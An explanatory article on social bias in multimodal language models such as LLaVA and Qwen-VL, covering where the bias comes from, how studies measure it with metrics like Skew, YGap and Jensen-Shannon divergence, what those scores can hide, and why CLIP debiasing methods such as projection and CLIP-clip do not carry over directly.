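# Reducing social bias in large autoregressive multimodal models

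## What is social bias in a multimodal language model, and where does it come from?

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and writes text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Examples include LLaVA, Qwen-VL, InternVL and the image-reading versions of GPT and Gemini. Papers also call them MLLMs, LVLMs, generative VLMs or vision-language assistants. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about photographs and describe a scene to someone who cannot see it. A model shows social bias when its answers about people vary with a perceived characteristic, such as gender, race or age, that should not affect the answer. Researchers call such a characteristic a protected attribute.

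A visually impaired user asks an assistant which person in a picture is the doctor. The picture shows a man and a woman, both dressed as doctors, but the assistant names only the man. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) open *DSO*, a paper from Apple, with a similar scenario and measure how strong this tendency is. They showed five open-weight models pairs of pictures, a man and a woman in the same occupation, and asked who held that occupation. A model without gender bias would pick each equally often. For each occupation, they calculated the difference between the share of answers that fit the gender stereotype and the share that went against it, then averaged the size of that gap over all occupations. Before any debiasing, the models scored between 25.8% and 32.7%. If each answer names exactly one person, a gap of 30 points means a 65 to 35 split. When only one of the two people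 had the job in question, the same models picked the right person 92.4% to 96.5% of the time. The models could therefore recognize occupations from visual cues, but gender influenced their choice when those cues fit both people equally.

### From image to answer

In the usual design, a vision encoder divides the image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small network, the projector, then maps these vectors into the space of the language model's word vectors. The language model processes the resulting visual tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, the encoder divides an image of 336 × 336 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens. The encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters and the language model has 6.7 or 13 billion, so nearly all of the parameters are in the language model.

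At each step the language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Write *v* for the visual tokens, *x* for the question and *y*₁ to *y*ₜ for the tokens of the answer up to step *t*. The probability of a whole answer of *T* tokens is then a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid v, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid v, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

"Autoregressive" means that every token depends on the image, the question and everything the model has already written. A gendered word early in a caption therefore changes the probabilities of all the words after it. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) examines a single factor of the product. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to "his" and "her" as the next token, given a photograph and an unfinished sentence such as "The doctor and".

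LLaVA and many other models take their vision encoder from CLIP, which is trained with a different, contrastive objective. CLIP maps a whole image to one vector and a whole caption to another, and training raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. It outputs a similarity score and has no language model to supply an answer, so it doesn't generate a sequence of tokens in which each depends on the ones before it.

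### Three kinds of harm

The doctor case is an example of stereotyped attribution. The model assigns a job, skill or character trait to a person based on the person's group, because the picture contains no other information to base it on.

Bias can take more forms in free text, where two captions can both be accurate and still differ in tone, emphasis, or the life story they invent. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for captions that stereotype a disabled person, describe the person in terms of deficits, or move from describing the picture to interpreting it. There is no answer key for such differences, so researchers fall back on word counts, toxicity classifiers, and other language models as judges.

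Unequal accuracy, where a model answers correctly more often for some groups than for others, is easier to measure because the question has a right answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Large Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Demographic Attributes and Prompts*, tested this on 5,481 real photographs, each showing one person in one of 13 occupations. They asked each model to choose the person's occupation from a list of 52. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right for 75% of people with light skin and 62% of people with dark skin, while LLaVA-1.5-7B was right for 55% and 38%. Only 325 of the photographs show dark skin, and the figures pool all 13 occupations, so part of the gap could come from a different mix of jobs in each group. The gaps also depended on the wording of the question. When the team named an occupation and asked the model to confirm it, GPT-4o's skin-tone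 gap shrank to one point. GPT-4o was about three points more accurate for women when choosing from the list, but eleven points more accurate for men when confirming a named occupation.

A model can do badly on one of these counts and well on another, so any judgment of its bias has to specify the task. Xiang and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-vision, a small Microsoft model, had almost identical gender error rates for men and women when it wrote captions for one standard photo set. On the "his" or "her" test, its error rate was 13 points higher for men in one version and 36 points higher in another. MiniCPM-o 2.6 was also close to even in captioning, but its error rates on the pronoun test were 28 and 45 points higher for women. Among the newer models in the same study, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B had pronoun gaps of under 5 points, in opposite directions.

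### An audit of 22 open models

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (Girrbach et al., 2024) audits 22 open models for stereotyped attribution. Their language components range from under 1 billion to 34 billion parameters. The team assembled 5,000 photographs of adults, half of them women, from existing collections. They excluded pictures in which a separate model detected a recognisable job, because the effect of a uniform or a toolbox could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of gender.

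The researchers paired each photograph with questions about 20 personality traits, 21 work skills and 40 occupations. A typical question was "Can this person work independently?" Nothing in a portrait justifies a "yes" to such a question. The model had to choose a letter for yes, no or unsure, and the researchers varied the wording and the order of the options. They recorded the probability the model gave to the "yes" letter, averaged it separately for men and women, and called the attribute biased if a t-test found a difference between the two averages at p < 0.001.

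By that standard, more than 65% of the traits were biased in every model except MobileVLM-1.7B, where about 15% were. That model is very small and also followed the answer format poorly. Models fairly consistently linked "moody", "arrogant", "stubborn" and "irritable" with men, and "friendly", "creative" and "generous" with women, though they also linked "wise" and "humble" with men. Of the skills, only "lead" and "work under pressure" leaned clearly male, while considerably more leaned female.

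The models' gender associations for occupations generally follow the American labour market. Construction worker, carpenter and mechanic leaned male, while nurse, secretary, receptionist and hairdresser leaned female. In the InternVL2 and Bunny families, the rank correlation between a model's lean and the share of women in each job in 2023 US employment statistics mostly exceeded 0.7. The oddest exception was "cleaner", which the models associated with men although the statistic the team matched to it is 88% female.

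Some of the stronger models were more biased on occupations, a result the paper describes as surprising. InternVL2-4B, 8B and 26B showed significant bias on over 80% of occupations, against less than 40% for most models in the older LLaVA-1.5 and MobileVLM families. One plausible explanation is that better models have learned real-world statistics more accurately, including those people don't want applied to individuals. The pattern did not hold for skills, where the two most biased models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MobileVLM-7B, were not among the strongest. The score counts how many attributes show a detectable difference but does not measure the size of the difference.

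Larger models chose "unsure", the sensible answer, more often, and InternVL2-26B did so in 57% of cases. But InternVL2-26B was also among the most biased models on occupations, because the test measures the probability of "yes" even when another answer is more likely. A user who sees only the final answer would miss some of this bias. Still, most of the pattern remained when the team repeated the analysis with the answers the models would have given.

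### Counterfactual images

Real photographs of men and women also differ in things like clothes, posture, background and lighting. Sets of counterfactual images are meant to remove those differences by varying a protected attribute and keeping the images otherwise as alike as possible. A difference in the model's answers then suggests that the attribute caused it.

Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, applied the idea to free text. Their 171,000 pictures, made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, show people at work. One set might contain the same scene with twelve versions of the person, covering six perceived races and two genders; other sets vary body type, age or tattoos. The team used the same prompts with every picture, such as a request for five keywords describing the person's characteristics.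 They tested LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, BakLLaVA, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-Gemma, plus GPT-4o on a smaller sample. These models all date from 2023 and 2024, so the study is now a historical baseline, but its 57 million answers let researchers examine rare outputs in a way that smaller studies cannot.

A classifier scored every answer for toxicity from 0 to 1, and within each set the team subtracted the lowest score from the highest. Most gaps were small, but a few were large. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, on the keyword prompt and pictures varying body type and gender, the average gap was 0.21, while one set in ten reached 0.42 or more. Black men and women appear in two of every twelve race-and-gender pictures, yet they accounted for 40% to 50% of the highest-toxicity answers in the extreme sets. Obese people appear in two of every ten body-type pictures and accounted for 60% to 80%. GPT-4o produced less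 toxic text, partly because it refused more requests, but its refusals were also unequal. It declined 4% to 6% of requests about obese people, roughly five times its rate for other groups. When the team asked for numerical ratings of job performance, they mostly found no meaningful differences between groups, though obesity was again the exception.

Some scholars reject the counterfactual method on principle. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, for example, has argued that one cannot change a person's race and hold the rest of their life constant. Howard and colleagues agree that this is true of people, but reply that they are altering pictures, which seems right for this purpose. Wu and colleagues raise the more practical worry that an image generator has biases too, and may change a person's expression or jacket along with their skin colour. But when Howard and colleagues ran their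 prompts on 4,934 real photographs, all five open models again produced their most toxic text for Black subjects.

In all of this work, "race" and "gender" mean perceived race and perceived gender. An annotator or a classifier assigned the label from appearance, or an image generator produced the picture from a prompt such as "Black woman". Nobody asked the people pictured how they identify. Researchers also nearly always treat gender as binary, usually because their datasets do. Race labels are less reliable than gender labels. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had two people label the same 648 pictures for race or ethnicity. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

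### Where the bias comes in

The language model is an obvious possible source of bias, since it writes the words. To test this, Howard and colleagues took the language model underneath each open multimodal model and replaced the picture with a sentence saying that it was looking at a picture of, for example, a Black male plumber. Each multimodal model's toxicity gaps correlated with those of its language model, from *r* = 0.50 for LLaVA-Gemma to 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The gaps were mostly larger in the multimodal model, except in InstructBLIP and LLaVA-Gemma, where they were about equal or smaller. So the multimodal model's bias resembles that of its language model, and adding vision often increases it. An earlier and shorter version of the study, *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals* (2024), had concluded that the choice of language model made relatively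 little difference to toxicity. The later test is more direct and deserves more weight, but this kind of correlation could also arise if certain occupations produced toxicity gaps in almost any model.

*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to look at the language side: vision-language models often favour linguistic cues over visual evidence. The paper covers wrong answers in general, not social bias, but a strong association between "nurse" and "she" in the language model could similarly determine the answer when the picture is ambiguous.

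The vision encoder adds its own associations, and their link to training data is unusually well documented. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions. Men appeared with crime-related captions 57% more often than their overall share would predict, people perceived as Black 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern about three times as often. For more than two thousand words describing social roles, the team then compared the share of women in pictures captioned with each word against the word's gender lean in CLIP models trained on that data. A linear fit accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's lean, depending on the test photographs. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the relevant pictures showed people who were not white.

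That is strong evidence about CLIP but only indirect evidence about multimodal language models, which the team did not test for inherited bias. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA is also OpenAI's, and OpenAI has not released the data it was trained on. It is a separate question how much of an encoder's bias remains after its output passes through the projector and a language model with several billion parameters.

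The 22-model audit allows a rough comparison, because many of its models share parts. All seven models below use the same CLIP encoder.

| Model | Language model | Occupations with significant gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna 7B | under 40% |
| MobileVLM-7B | Vicuna 7B | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Vicuna 13B | under 40% |
| LLaVA-RLHF-13B | Vicuna 13B | 53% |
| BakLLaVA | Mistral 7B, v0.1 | under 40% |
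| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.2 | 72% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Hermes-34B | Nous Hermes 2 Yi 34B | 80% |

The figure ranges from under 40% to 80% even among models with the same encoder, so the encoder cannot explain that spread. The audit suggests that the language model may be responsible, since the two LLaVA-1.6 models built on Vicuna rank well below the two in the table. But the models within each Vicuna pair in the table share a language model and still differ, and the two Mistral models, which use different versions of Mistral, differ even more.

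The remaining possible sources of bias are the projector, the training procedure, and the instruction data, which consists of images, questions and model answers used to teach the combined system to respond to requests. If those answers describe women as friendly and men as leaders, the model learns to write that way. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data because LLaVA-RLHF, for example, was also trained on human preferences. The direction of the difference also varies. LLaVA-RLHF-13B was more biased than LLaVA-1.5-13B on occupations, but on skills LLaVA-RLHF-7B showed significant bias on 10% of items, compared with 95% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A controlled experiment would instead retrain a single model on different instruction sets and change nothing else.

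The prompt can change a model's bias even when its weights are fixed, because every answer token depends on everything in the prompt. Xiang and colleagues used this by placing worked examples before the question. On one version of the pronoun test, MiniCPM-o 2.6 initially had an error rate 27.5 points higher on women than on men. After eight examples that showed only women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher on men.

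## How is the bias measured, and what can a score hide?

Researchers reduce thousands of answers to one bias score, using several methods that give conflicting results. Most results on debiasing multimodal language models come from five measures. A model can score well on any of them for reasons that have little to do with fairness.

### Counting significant differences

The simplest approach is to count biased attributes. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, the 22-model audit, does this with a two-sample t-test on the mean probability of "yes" for men and for women. The test divides the difference between the two means by its standard error:

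$$t = \frac{\mu_m - \mu_w}{\sqrt{s_m^2/n_m + s_w^2/n_w}}$$

Here *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the probability across pictures, and *n* is the number of pictures. In a large sample, p < 0.001 corresponds to a *t* above about 3.3 or below about −3.3. If 8 of 20 traits pass that threshold, the model scores 0.40.

Because *n* is in the formula, the score depends on the size of the test. Suppose a model's mean "yes" is 0.51 for men and 0.50 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 500 pictures of each gender, *t* is 1.6 and the trait counts as unbiased. With 5,000 of each, *t* is 5 and the same trait counts as biased. A large test can therefore flag trivial differences, and a small one can lack the statistical power to detect the bias that remains in a debiased model.

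*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the size of the bias with YGap, the share of men for whom the model answers "yes" minus the share of women. Using more pictures makes this estimate more precise without making it larger. But YGap uses only final answers, so it misses a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.9 for men to 0.6 for women if the model still answers "yes" for both.

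### Skew

Cheng, Guo and colleagues, in *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, ask which people end up with a given label. For a group *a* and a label *c*, they compare the group's share among people the model predicts to have the label, γ̂, with its share among people who truly have it, γ:

$$\text{Skew}_{a|c} = \ln \frac{\hat{\gamma}_{a|c}}{\gamma_{a|c}}$$

If women are 50% of the true nurses but 80% of the predicted ones, Skew is ln 1.6 = 0.47 for women and ln 0.4 = −0.92 for men. A fair model scores 0 for both. MaxSkew is the highest value among the groups for one label and MinSkew the lowest. Averaging each over all labels gives MaxSkew@C and MinSkew@C. Suppose the same model also has a doctor label, where men are half of the true doctors and 60% of the predicted ones. Its MaxSkew there is 0.18 and its MinSkew −0.22, so the two averages are 0.33 and −0.57. (Papers on CLIP use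 a similar name, MaxSkew@k, for the gender balance among the top *k* images that a search returns.)

The logarithm makes the scale lopsided. A group that never appears in the predictions has a Skew of minus infinity, while the upper limit depends on the group's true share and is ln 2 = 0.69 for half the population or ln 7 = 1.95 for one of seven equal groups. Cheng and colleagues report a MaxSkew@C of 3.98 for the original LLaVA-7B on education labels. With natural logarithms, a score that high requires groups that make up less than 2% of the people with a label, yet they describe the dataset as balanced. A different base combined with finer groups, such as combinations of race, gender and age, could explain it. Either way, these scores are better for ranking models within the paper than for judging how unequal the predictions were.

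They begin their question with "Based on the race, gender, and age of the face" and tell the model to choose from a list of labels. The score therefore seems to measure how a model stereotypes when told to, more than how often it does so unprompted.

### Gaps that cancel out

Monteiro Paes and colleagues summarise their stereotype gaps in two ways. With Δ(*o*) for the gap in occupation *o*, counted as positive when the answers lean towards the stereotype, these are:

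$$\text{Per-occupation bias} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o} |\Delta(o)| \qquad \text{Overall gap} = \sum_{o} P(o)\,\Delta(o)$$

*O* is the set of occupations and *P*(*o*) is the fraction of test cases that involve occupation *o*. A model might pick the man 70% of the time whether the user wants the doctor or the nurse. Its gap is then +0.4 for doctors, which fits the stereotype, and −0.4 for nurses, which goes against it. With equal numbers of doctor and nurse cases, the overall gap is zero even though the model favours men in both jobs, while the per-occupation bias is 0.4. The paper treats per-occupation bias as the main score because a debiasing method can lower the overall gap just by producing more anti-stereotypical answers.

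Because that score uses absolute values, chance deviations in opposite directions don't cancel, and random variation looks like bias. With 100 independent answers per job, each naming one person, a perfectly fair model would still score about 0.08 on average. A drop from 0.30 to 0.10 could therefore mean that nearly all the bias was removed.

### Comparing whole sets of answers

Some questions have more than two possible answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, had models place the person in a portrait in one of six salary brackets. They compared each group's distribution of answers, *p*₉, with the pooled distribution *p* for everyone, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

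$$\text{JSD}(p_g \,\|\, p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_g \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_g + p)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio between two distributions: KL(*p* ‖ *m*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*). Suppose there are only two brackets, and a model puts 70% of men and 30% of women in the higher one. The pooled distribution is 50/50, and the midpoint *m* between it and the men's distribution is 60/40. The Jensen-Shannon divergence for men averages the KL divergences of those two distributions from *m*, which gives 0.021. Papers often multiply this by 1,000 and would report 21.

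The measure picks up differences in the shape of the distributions that a comparison of averages can miss. If a model put every woman in the middle of three equally spaced salary brackets, half the men in the lowest and half in the highest, both groups would have the same average salary. The divergence would be 0.216, the highest possible value for two groups of equal size compared with their pool. But the divergence doesn't show which group is given higher salaries, so Chen and colleagues also report how far each group's average lies above or below a reference group's.

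A model that gives everyone the same answer scores zero for bias. DeepSeek-VL2 mostly repeated one option, so its divergences were uniformly small. The team concluded that the model's average gaps were uninformative and left them out.

### Combining quality and equality

In medicine the concern is usually unequal quality. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, study models that write reports on chest X-rays. Such reports rarely contain words like "he" or "she", so counting gendered words is little use, and leaving out a finding can harm a patient as much as inventing one. They score each whole report against a reference with some quality metric *M*, average it within each group, and take the gap Δ*M* between the best-served and worst-served groups. A uniformly bad model would have a tiny gap, so they also compute an equity-scaled score:

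$$\text{ES-}M = \frac{M}{1 + \Delta M}$$

The correction is only partial. A model with a quality score of 40 and a gap of 3 gets 40/4 = 10. One with a score of 12 and a gap of 0.1 gets 12/1.1 = 10.9 and ranks higher, although its reports are much worse for every group.

The ranking even depends on the units. When the same results are expressed as fractions of 1 instead of points out of 100, the first model gets 0.40/1.03 = 0.39 and the second gets 0.12/1.001 = 0.12, which reverses their order. Readers need the raw quality score and the raw gap to make sense of the combined figure.

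### What else differs between the pictures

All five measures attribute a difference in answers to a difference in group, which is only safe if the pictures are otherwise alike. Hirota and colleagues checked this for four common collections of real photographs by training classifiers to predict a person's gender from one kind of background information at a time. The classifiers were right 71% to 81% of the time when given only a list of the objects in the picture, and 58% to 66% of the time when given only the background with the person blacked out, compared with 50% for guessing.

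Hirota and colleagues then altered the pictures slightly and measured YGap again. Lightly blurring the background changed LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score on one collection by 166%, and blacking out 10% of the objects changed Qwen2-VL-7B's score on another by 41%. These are relative changes, so a gap that went from 1 point to 2.7 would count as a 170% change, though the team excluded gaps near zero. The experiment shows that the score depends on more than the person, but it can't establish which of the two scores is the true one. The team recommends publishing this sensitivity next to any bias figure. The 22-model audit should be less affected, because it cropped pictures to the person where the originals showed more of the scene.

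Synthetic images let researchers control the background, but the image generator adds its own associations. Cheng and colleagues generated their test pictures from prompts such as one for a "pleasant" person with a friendly smile and a relaxed posture. The prompt also serves as the true label, so if the generator draws less convincing smiles for old men, a model that accurately detects fewer smiles will appear biased against them. Race comparisons are also better controlled than gender ones, because the method edits one base image to vary race but creates separate base images for each gender and age. After strict filtering, 12,019 of more than 50,000 test images remained.

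*Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) generates each scene and its two characters separately, and matches the characters on age, gender and race except where one of these is being tested. People check the results, but the automatic filtering and labelling still rely on a Qwen vision model. Several of the 23 models tested are also Qwen models, so the pictures that pass the filter may favour them.

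Chen and colleagues started from 48 real photographs and used an image editor to change only the face, giving ten versions of each photograph across five races and two genders. The edited faces showed the intended race and gender in 97.9% of cases. They also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on the less controlled real photographs from *VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025). On the salary question, the divergence for men was 11.7 with the *VisBias* photographs and 4.7 with the edited faces. For Middle Eastern people, it was 25.8 and 2.1. Part of what looks like bias in ordinary photographs therefore probably comes from clothes and settings. But on the education question, the divergence for Black people was higher with the edited faces, 4.9 against 2.5, so uncontrolled pictures can also mask an effect. Editing a face can also change a person's apparent age or expression, and eight photographs per occupation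 is a small sample.

### Multiple choice against free text

Multiple-choice tests are popular because a program can score them. They miss most of what a model does when it writes freely, including the details and adjectives it uses and the assumptions in its text about a person's life. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that multiple-choice scores agree only loosely with scores for free writing.

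*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) ran both multiple-choice and free-text tests on the same eight models and the same 1,505 real faces. Some of the multiple-choice questions, such as whether a person is a nurse or a doctor, cannot be answered from the picture, so the right choice is "cannot tell". For these questions, the table gives the share on which the model chose a label anyway and the gap in that share between demographic groups. It also gives the share of free-text answers that a language model judged biased.

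| Model | Unsupported labels | Gap between groups | Biased free-text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 5.4% | 7.1 points | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.9% | 4.4 points | 1.8% |
| InternVL3 | 7.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.1% | 11.7 points | 7.8% |
| CogVLM | 30.6% | 2.7 points | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 31.9% | 8.1 points | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 82.2% | 9.3 points | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 99.0% | 0.7 points | 14.6% |

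Across the eight models, the rank correlation between unsupported labels and biased free text is 0.55. The correlation between the group gap and biased free text is −0.31, so a smaller gap does not indicate less biased free text among these models. Llama-3.2-Vision has the smallest gap because it labels nearly everyone without evidence. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, and the free-text questions cover different topics from the multiple-choice ones, which may explain some of the disagreement.

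*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) removes that second problem by keeping the questions the same and changing only the answer format. The test used only text. In one item, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is scared of failing, and the question is who is bad at maths. Llama 8B chose the girl from a list of options but wrote "Neither of them" in free text. Gemma 12B chose "undetermined" from the list but wrote "The boy". Across the study, changing the format substantially altered the measured results and even reversed some rankings. Merzlyakova and colleagues attribute these reversals to the behaviour each format elicits, including refusals in free text. Nobody has yet shown this as cleanly for questions about pictures, but there is little reason to expect the formats to agree there.

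Even two closed formats can give opposite results. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-5 a male and a female version of the same person and asked who looked more educated, it tended to pick the man, but when it saw one portrait at a time and chose an education level, it rated women higher.

Free-text scores have weaknesses too. The judge in *Bias in the Picture* (2025) scores an answer by the percentage of its opinions that are biased. An answer whose only opinion is biased scores 100, while an answer with the same opinion and nine harmless ones scores 10, so a model could lower its score by adding harmless opinions. Most tests of either kind use only the first response, as *DeepBias* (2026) observes, so they miss stereotypes that appear only after a follow-up question.

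### Refusals and "cannot tell"

Many tests treat "unknown" as the fair answer. In *Melange*, the score is the share of neutral answers. Rezaei and colleagues warn that a high score can mean that a model is unbiased, avoids every question, or can't interpret the picture well enough to favor an answer. To rule out the last possibility, they also asked models to identify the attributes shown, and the models were right 90% to 95% of the time. Poor image recognition therefore does not explain why the average share of neutral answers was 29 points lower with pictures than with the equivalent text.

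They also looked at which way the non-neutral answers leaned. Each scene comes with a negative question, such as who is out of touch with modern times, and a positive one, such as who is up to date. A model that always follows the stereotype picks the older person for the first and the younger person for the second. Counting only how often it picks the older person gives 50%, which looks like no bias. When the scoring accounted for whether the question was negative or positive, about three-quarters of the models' non-neutral answers followed the stereotype.

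Refusals are harder to handle because they leave nothing to compare. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on samples from four existing benchmarks. Between 35% and 100% of the responses were refusals or otherwise unusable. On questions from the 22-model audit, 97% of GPT-5's responses and 90% of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's were unusable. The audit's own method partly avoids this problem by measuring the probability of "yes" whatever the model finally answers, but that requires access to output probabilities.

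Dropping refusals and scoring only the remaining answers is risky because models refuse requests about some groups more often than others, which leaves a different selection of answers for each group. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused 51% of requests about people perceived as Asian and 35% about people perceived as Black. Phi-3.5-Vision's refusal rates ranged from 49% for people perceived as Middle Eastern to 65% for people perceived as Asian.

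Hirota and colleagues avoided this problem by attaching a face as the user's own photo and requesting a story about an imaginary person. No model refused. They then compared the characters' jobs and personalities using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. On a scale from 0 to 100, gender bias in the stories was 14.5 for GPT-5 and 48.0 for InternVL3.5-14B, the highest of the 20 models. But free-text tests can also give conflicting results. The team had the same models explain technical terms and compared the difficulty of the explanations given to male and female users. On that test, InternVL3.5-14B scored only 2.9, lower than GPT-5's 3.6.

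### Why every bias score needs a capability score

A debiased model can score as perfectly fair on some bias tests while doing worse on another and losing most of its accuracy on general tasks. *GGSS* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted several older debiasing methods to Pixtral-12B, which originally answered 53.6% of the questions correctly in MMStar, a general test of visual reasoning. One method reduced both racial bias in pairwise choices and a gender gap in telling nurses from doctors to exactly zero, but the model's MMStar accuracy under the two settings was only 6.9% and 5.3%. Its score on the third bias test, a Jensen-Shannon score on salary and education questions, rose to more than four times its original value.

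Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Hirota and colleagues used exam questions to look for unequal accuracy across groups. The LLaVA-1.6 models were close to random guessing on these questions, which made their accuracy almost equal across groups, so the team left them out of that comparison.

A general benchmark such as MMStar can miss a loss in the ability to describe people, because most of its questions have nothing to do with people's appearance. Sun and colleagues therefore tested separately whether models could still recognise race after their method was applied. At the strength that minimised bias, models became much worse at recognising race in close-ups of faces, while their MMStar accuracy barely changed. That loss would matter to a blind user who asks what the people in a family photograph look like.

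## Why do methods built for CLIP not carry over directly?

Most debiasing methods for vision-language models target CLIP, which represents an image as one vector and a text as another. These methods reduce bias by changing either vector or how well the two match. A multimodal language model receives hundreds of vectors per image and writes an answer, so most CLIP methods need considerable changes before they can run on it. Some of the underlying ideas still work after those changes, but the strongest settings can leave the model unable to recognise a person's race or gender.

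### How three CLIP methods work

CLIP can search a collection of portraits by scoring each one against a text query and returning the best matches. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) found that the top results for "a photo of a smart person" were mostly men. They kept both of CLIP's encoders frozen and added two trainable vectors in front of the words of each query. They trained a small classifier, called the adversary, to predict a person's gender from only the similarity scores between their portrait and ten queries about, for example, good, evil, smart or criminal people. At the same time, they trained the two vectors to make the adversary's predictions worse. If even a well-trained adversary does no better than guessing, the scores contain little information about gender.

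The extra vectors minimise this quantity:

$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{itc}}$$

Here ℒ_adv is the adversary's prediction error, ℒ_itc is CLIP's contrastive loss on ordinary captioned photographs, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Without the second term, CLIP could defeat the adversary by giving every portrait the same score for every query. When Berg and colleagues trained without this term, MaxSkew among the top 1,000 portraits fell by 69%, but the share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right photograph in its top five dropped from 85.9% to 64.2%. With both terms, MaxSkew fell by 52% and that share rose to 88.5%. The rise probably occurred because the contrastive training used photographs from the same collection as the test.

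The projection method needs no training. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, use text prompts to find directions that represent the unwanted attribute and write those directions as the columns of a matrix *A*. They then remove from the query's vector *z* everything that lies along them:

$$P_0 = I - A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}, \qquad z_{\text{debiased}} = P_0 z$$

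A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the first coordinate stand for gender, positive for male and negative for female, and let the second stand for being a doctor. The query "a photo of a doctor" has the vector (0.28, 0.96), so it leans slightly male. A portrait of a male doctor has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and a portrait of a female doctor has (−0.6, 0.8). The similarity scores are 0.94 for the man and 0.60 for the woman, and the man ranks first. With the gender direction *A* = (1, 0)ᵀ, the formula gives

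$$P_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The query becomes (0, 0.96), or (0, 1) after rescaling to length one, and both portraits now score 0.8.

A few prompts capture an attribute like gender only roughly. Chuang and colleagues therefore add a calibration step that uses pairs of prompts that should mean the same thing once gender is removed, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". This step shrinks the directions along which the prompts in each pair still differ.

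*Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2021) introduces CLIP-clip, which estimates the mutual information between each coordinate of the image vector and gender. This is how much knowing the coordinate's value reduces uncertainty about the gender label. CLIP-clip then deletes the *m* coordinates with the highest mutual information from both the image and text vectors. In the example above, it would delete the first coordinate and reach the same result as the projection. But if the whole example were rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate would mix gender and occupation equally, and deleting either coordinate would remove some information about both. The rotation would not affect how well the projection works. Berg and colleagues measured this tradeoff on real vectors at three settings. As CLIP-clip deleted more coordinates, the reduction in MaxSkew grew from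 48% to 76%, and the loss in retrieval performance grew from 4% to 26%.

Even within CLIP, images and text can carry different biases. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) found a significant link between men and careers in CLIP's image vectors, and significant biases about race and about gender and science in its text vectors. Deleting the same coordinates from both therefore doesn't reliably remove the bias from both. Correcting only one moves matching images and texts apart and lowers CLIP's accuracy. A single correction is even less likely to suit a vision encoder and a separately trained language model, since CLIP's two encoders are at least trained to align with each other.

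### What a multimodal language model does not have

All three methods assume a single vector for each image or text. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 visual tokens per image, and it isn't obvious which of them to correct. Some cover the face and others hair or clothing, and because the encoder's attention layers mix information between patches, even a background patch's token can contain information about the person. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (Jung, Jang and Wang, 2024) points out that a language model accepts only vectors of a fixed width, so deleting coordinates from these tokens doesn't work either. Replacing the deleted coordinates with zeros restores the width but can change what the vector means to the model.

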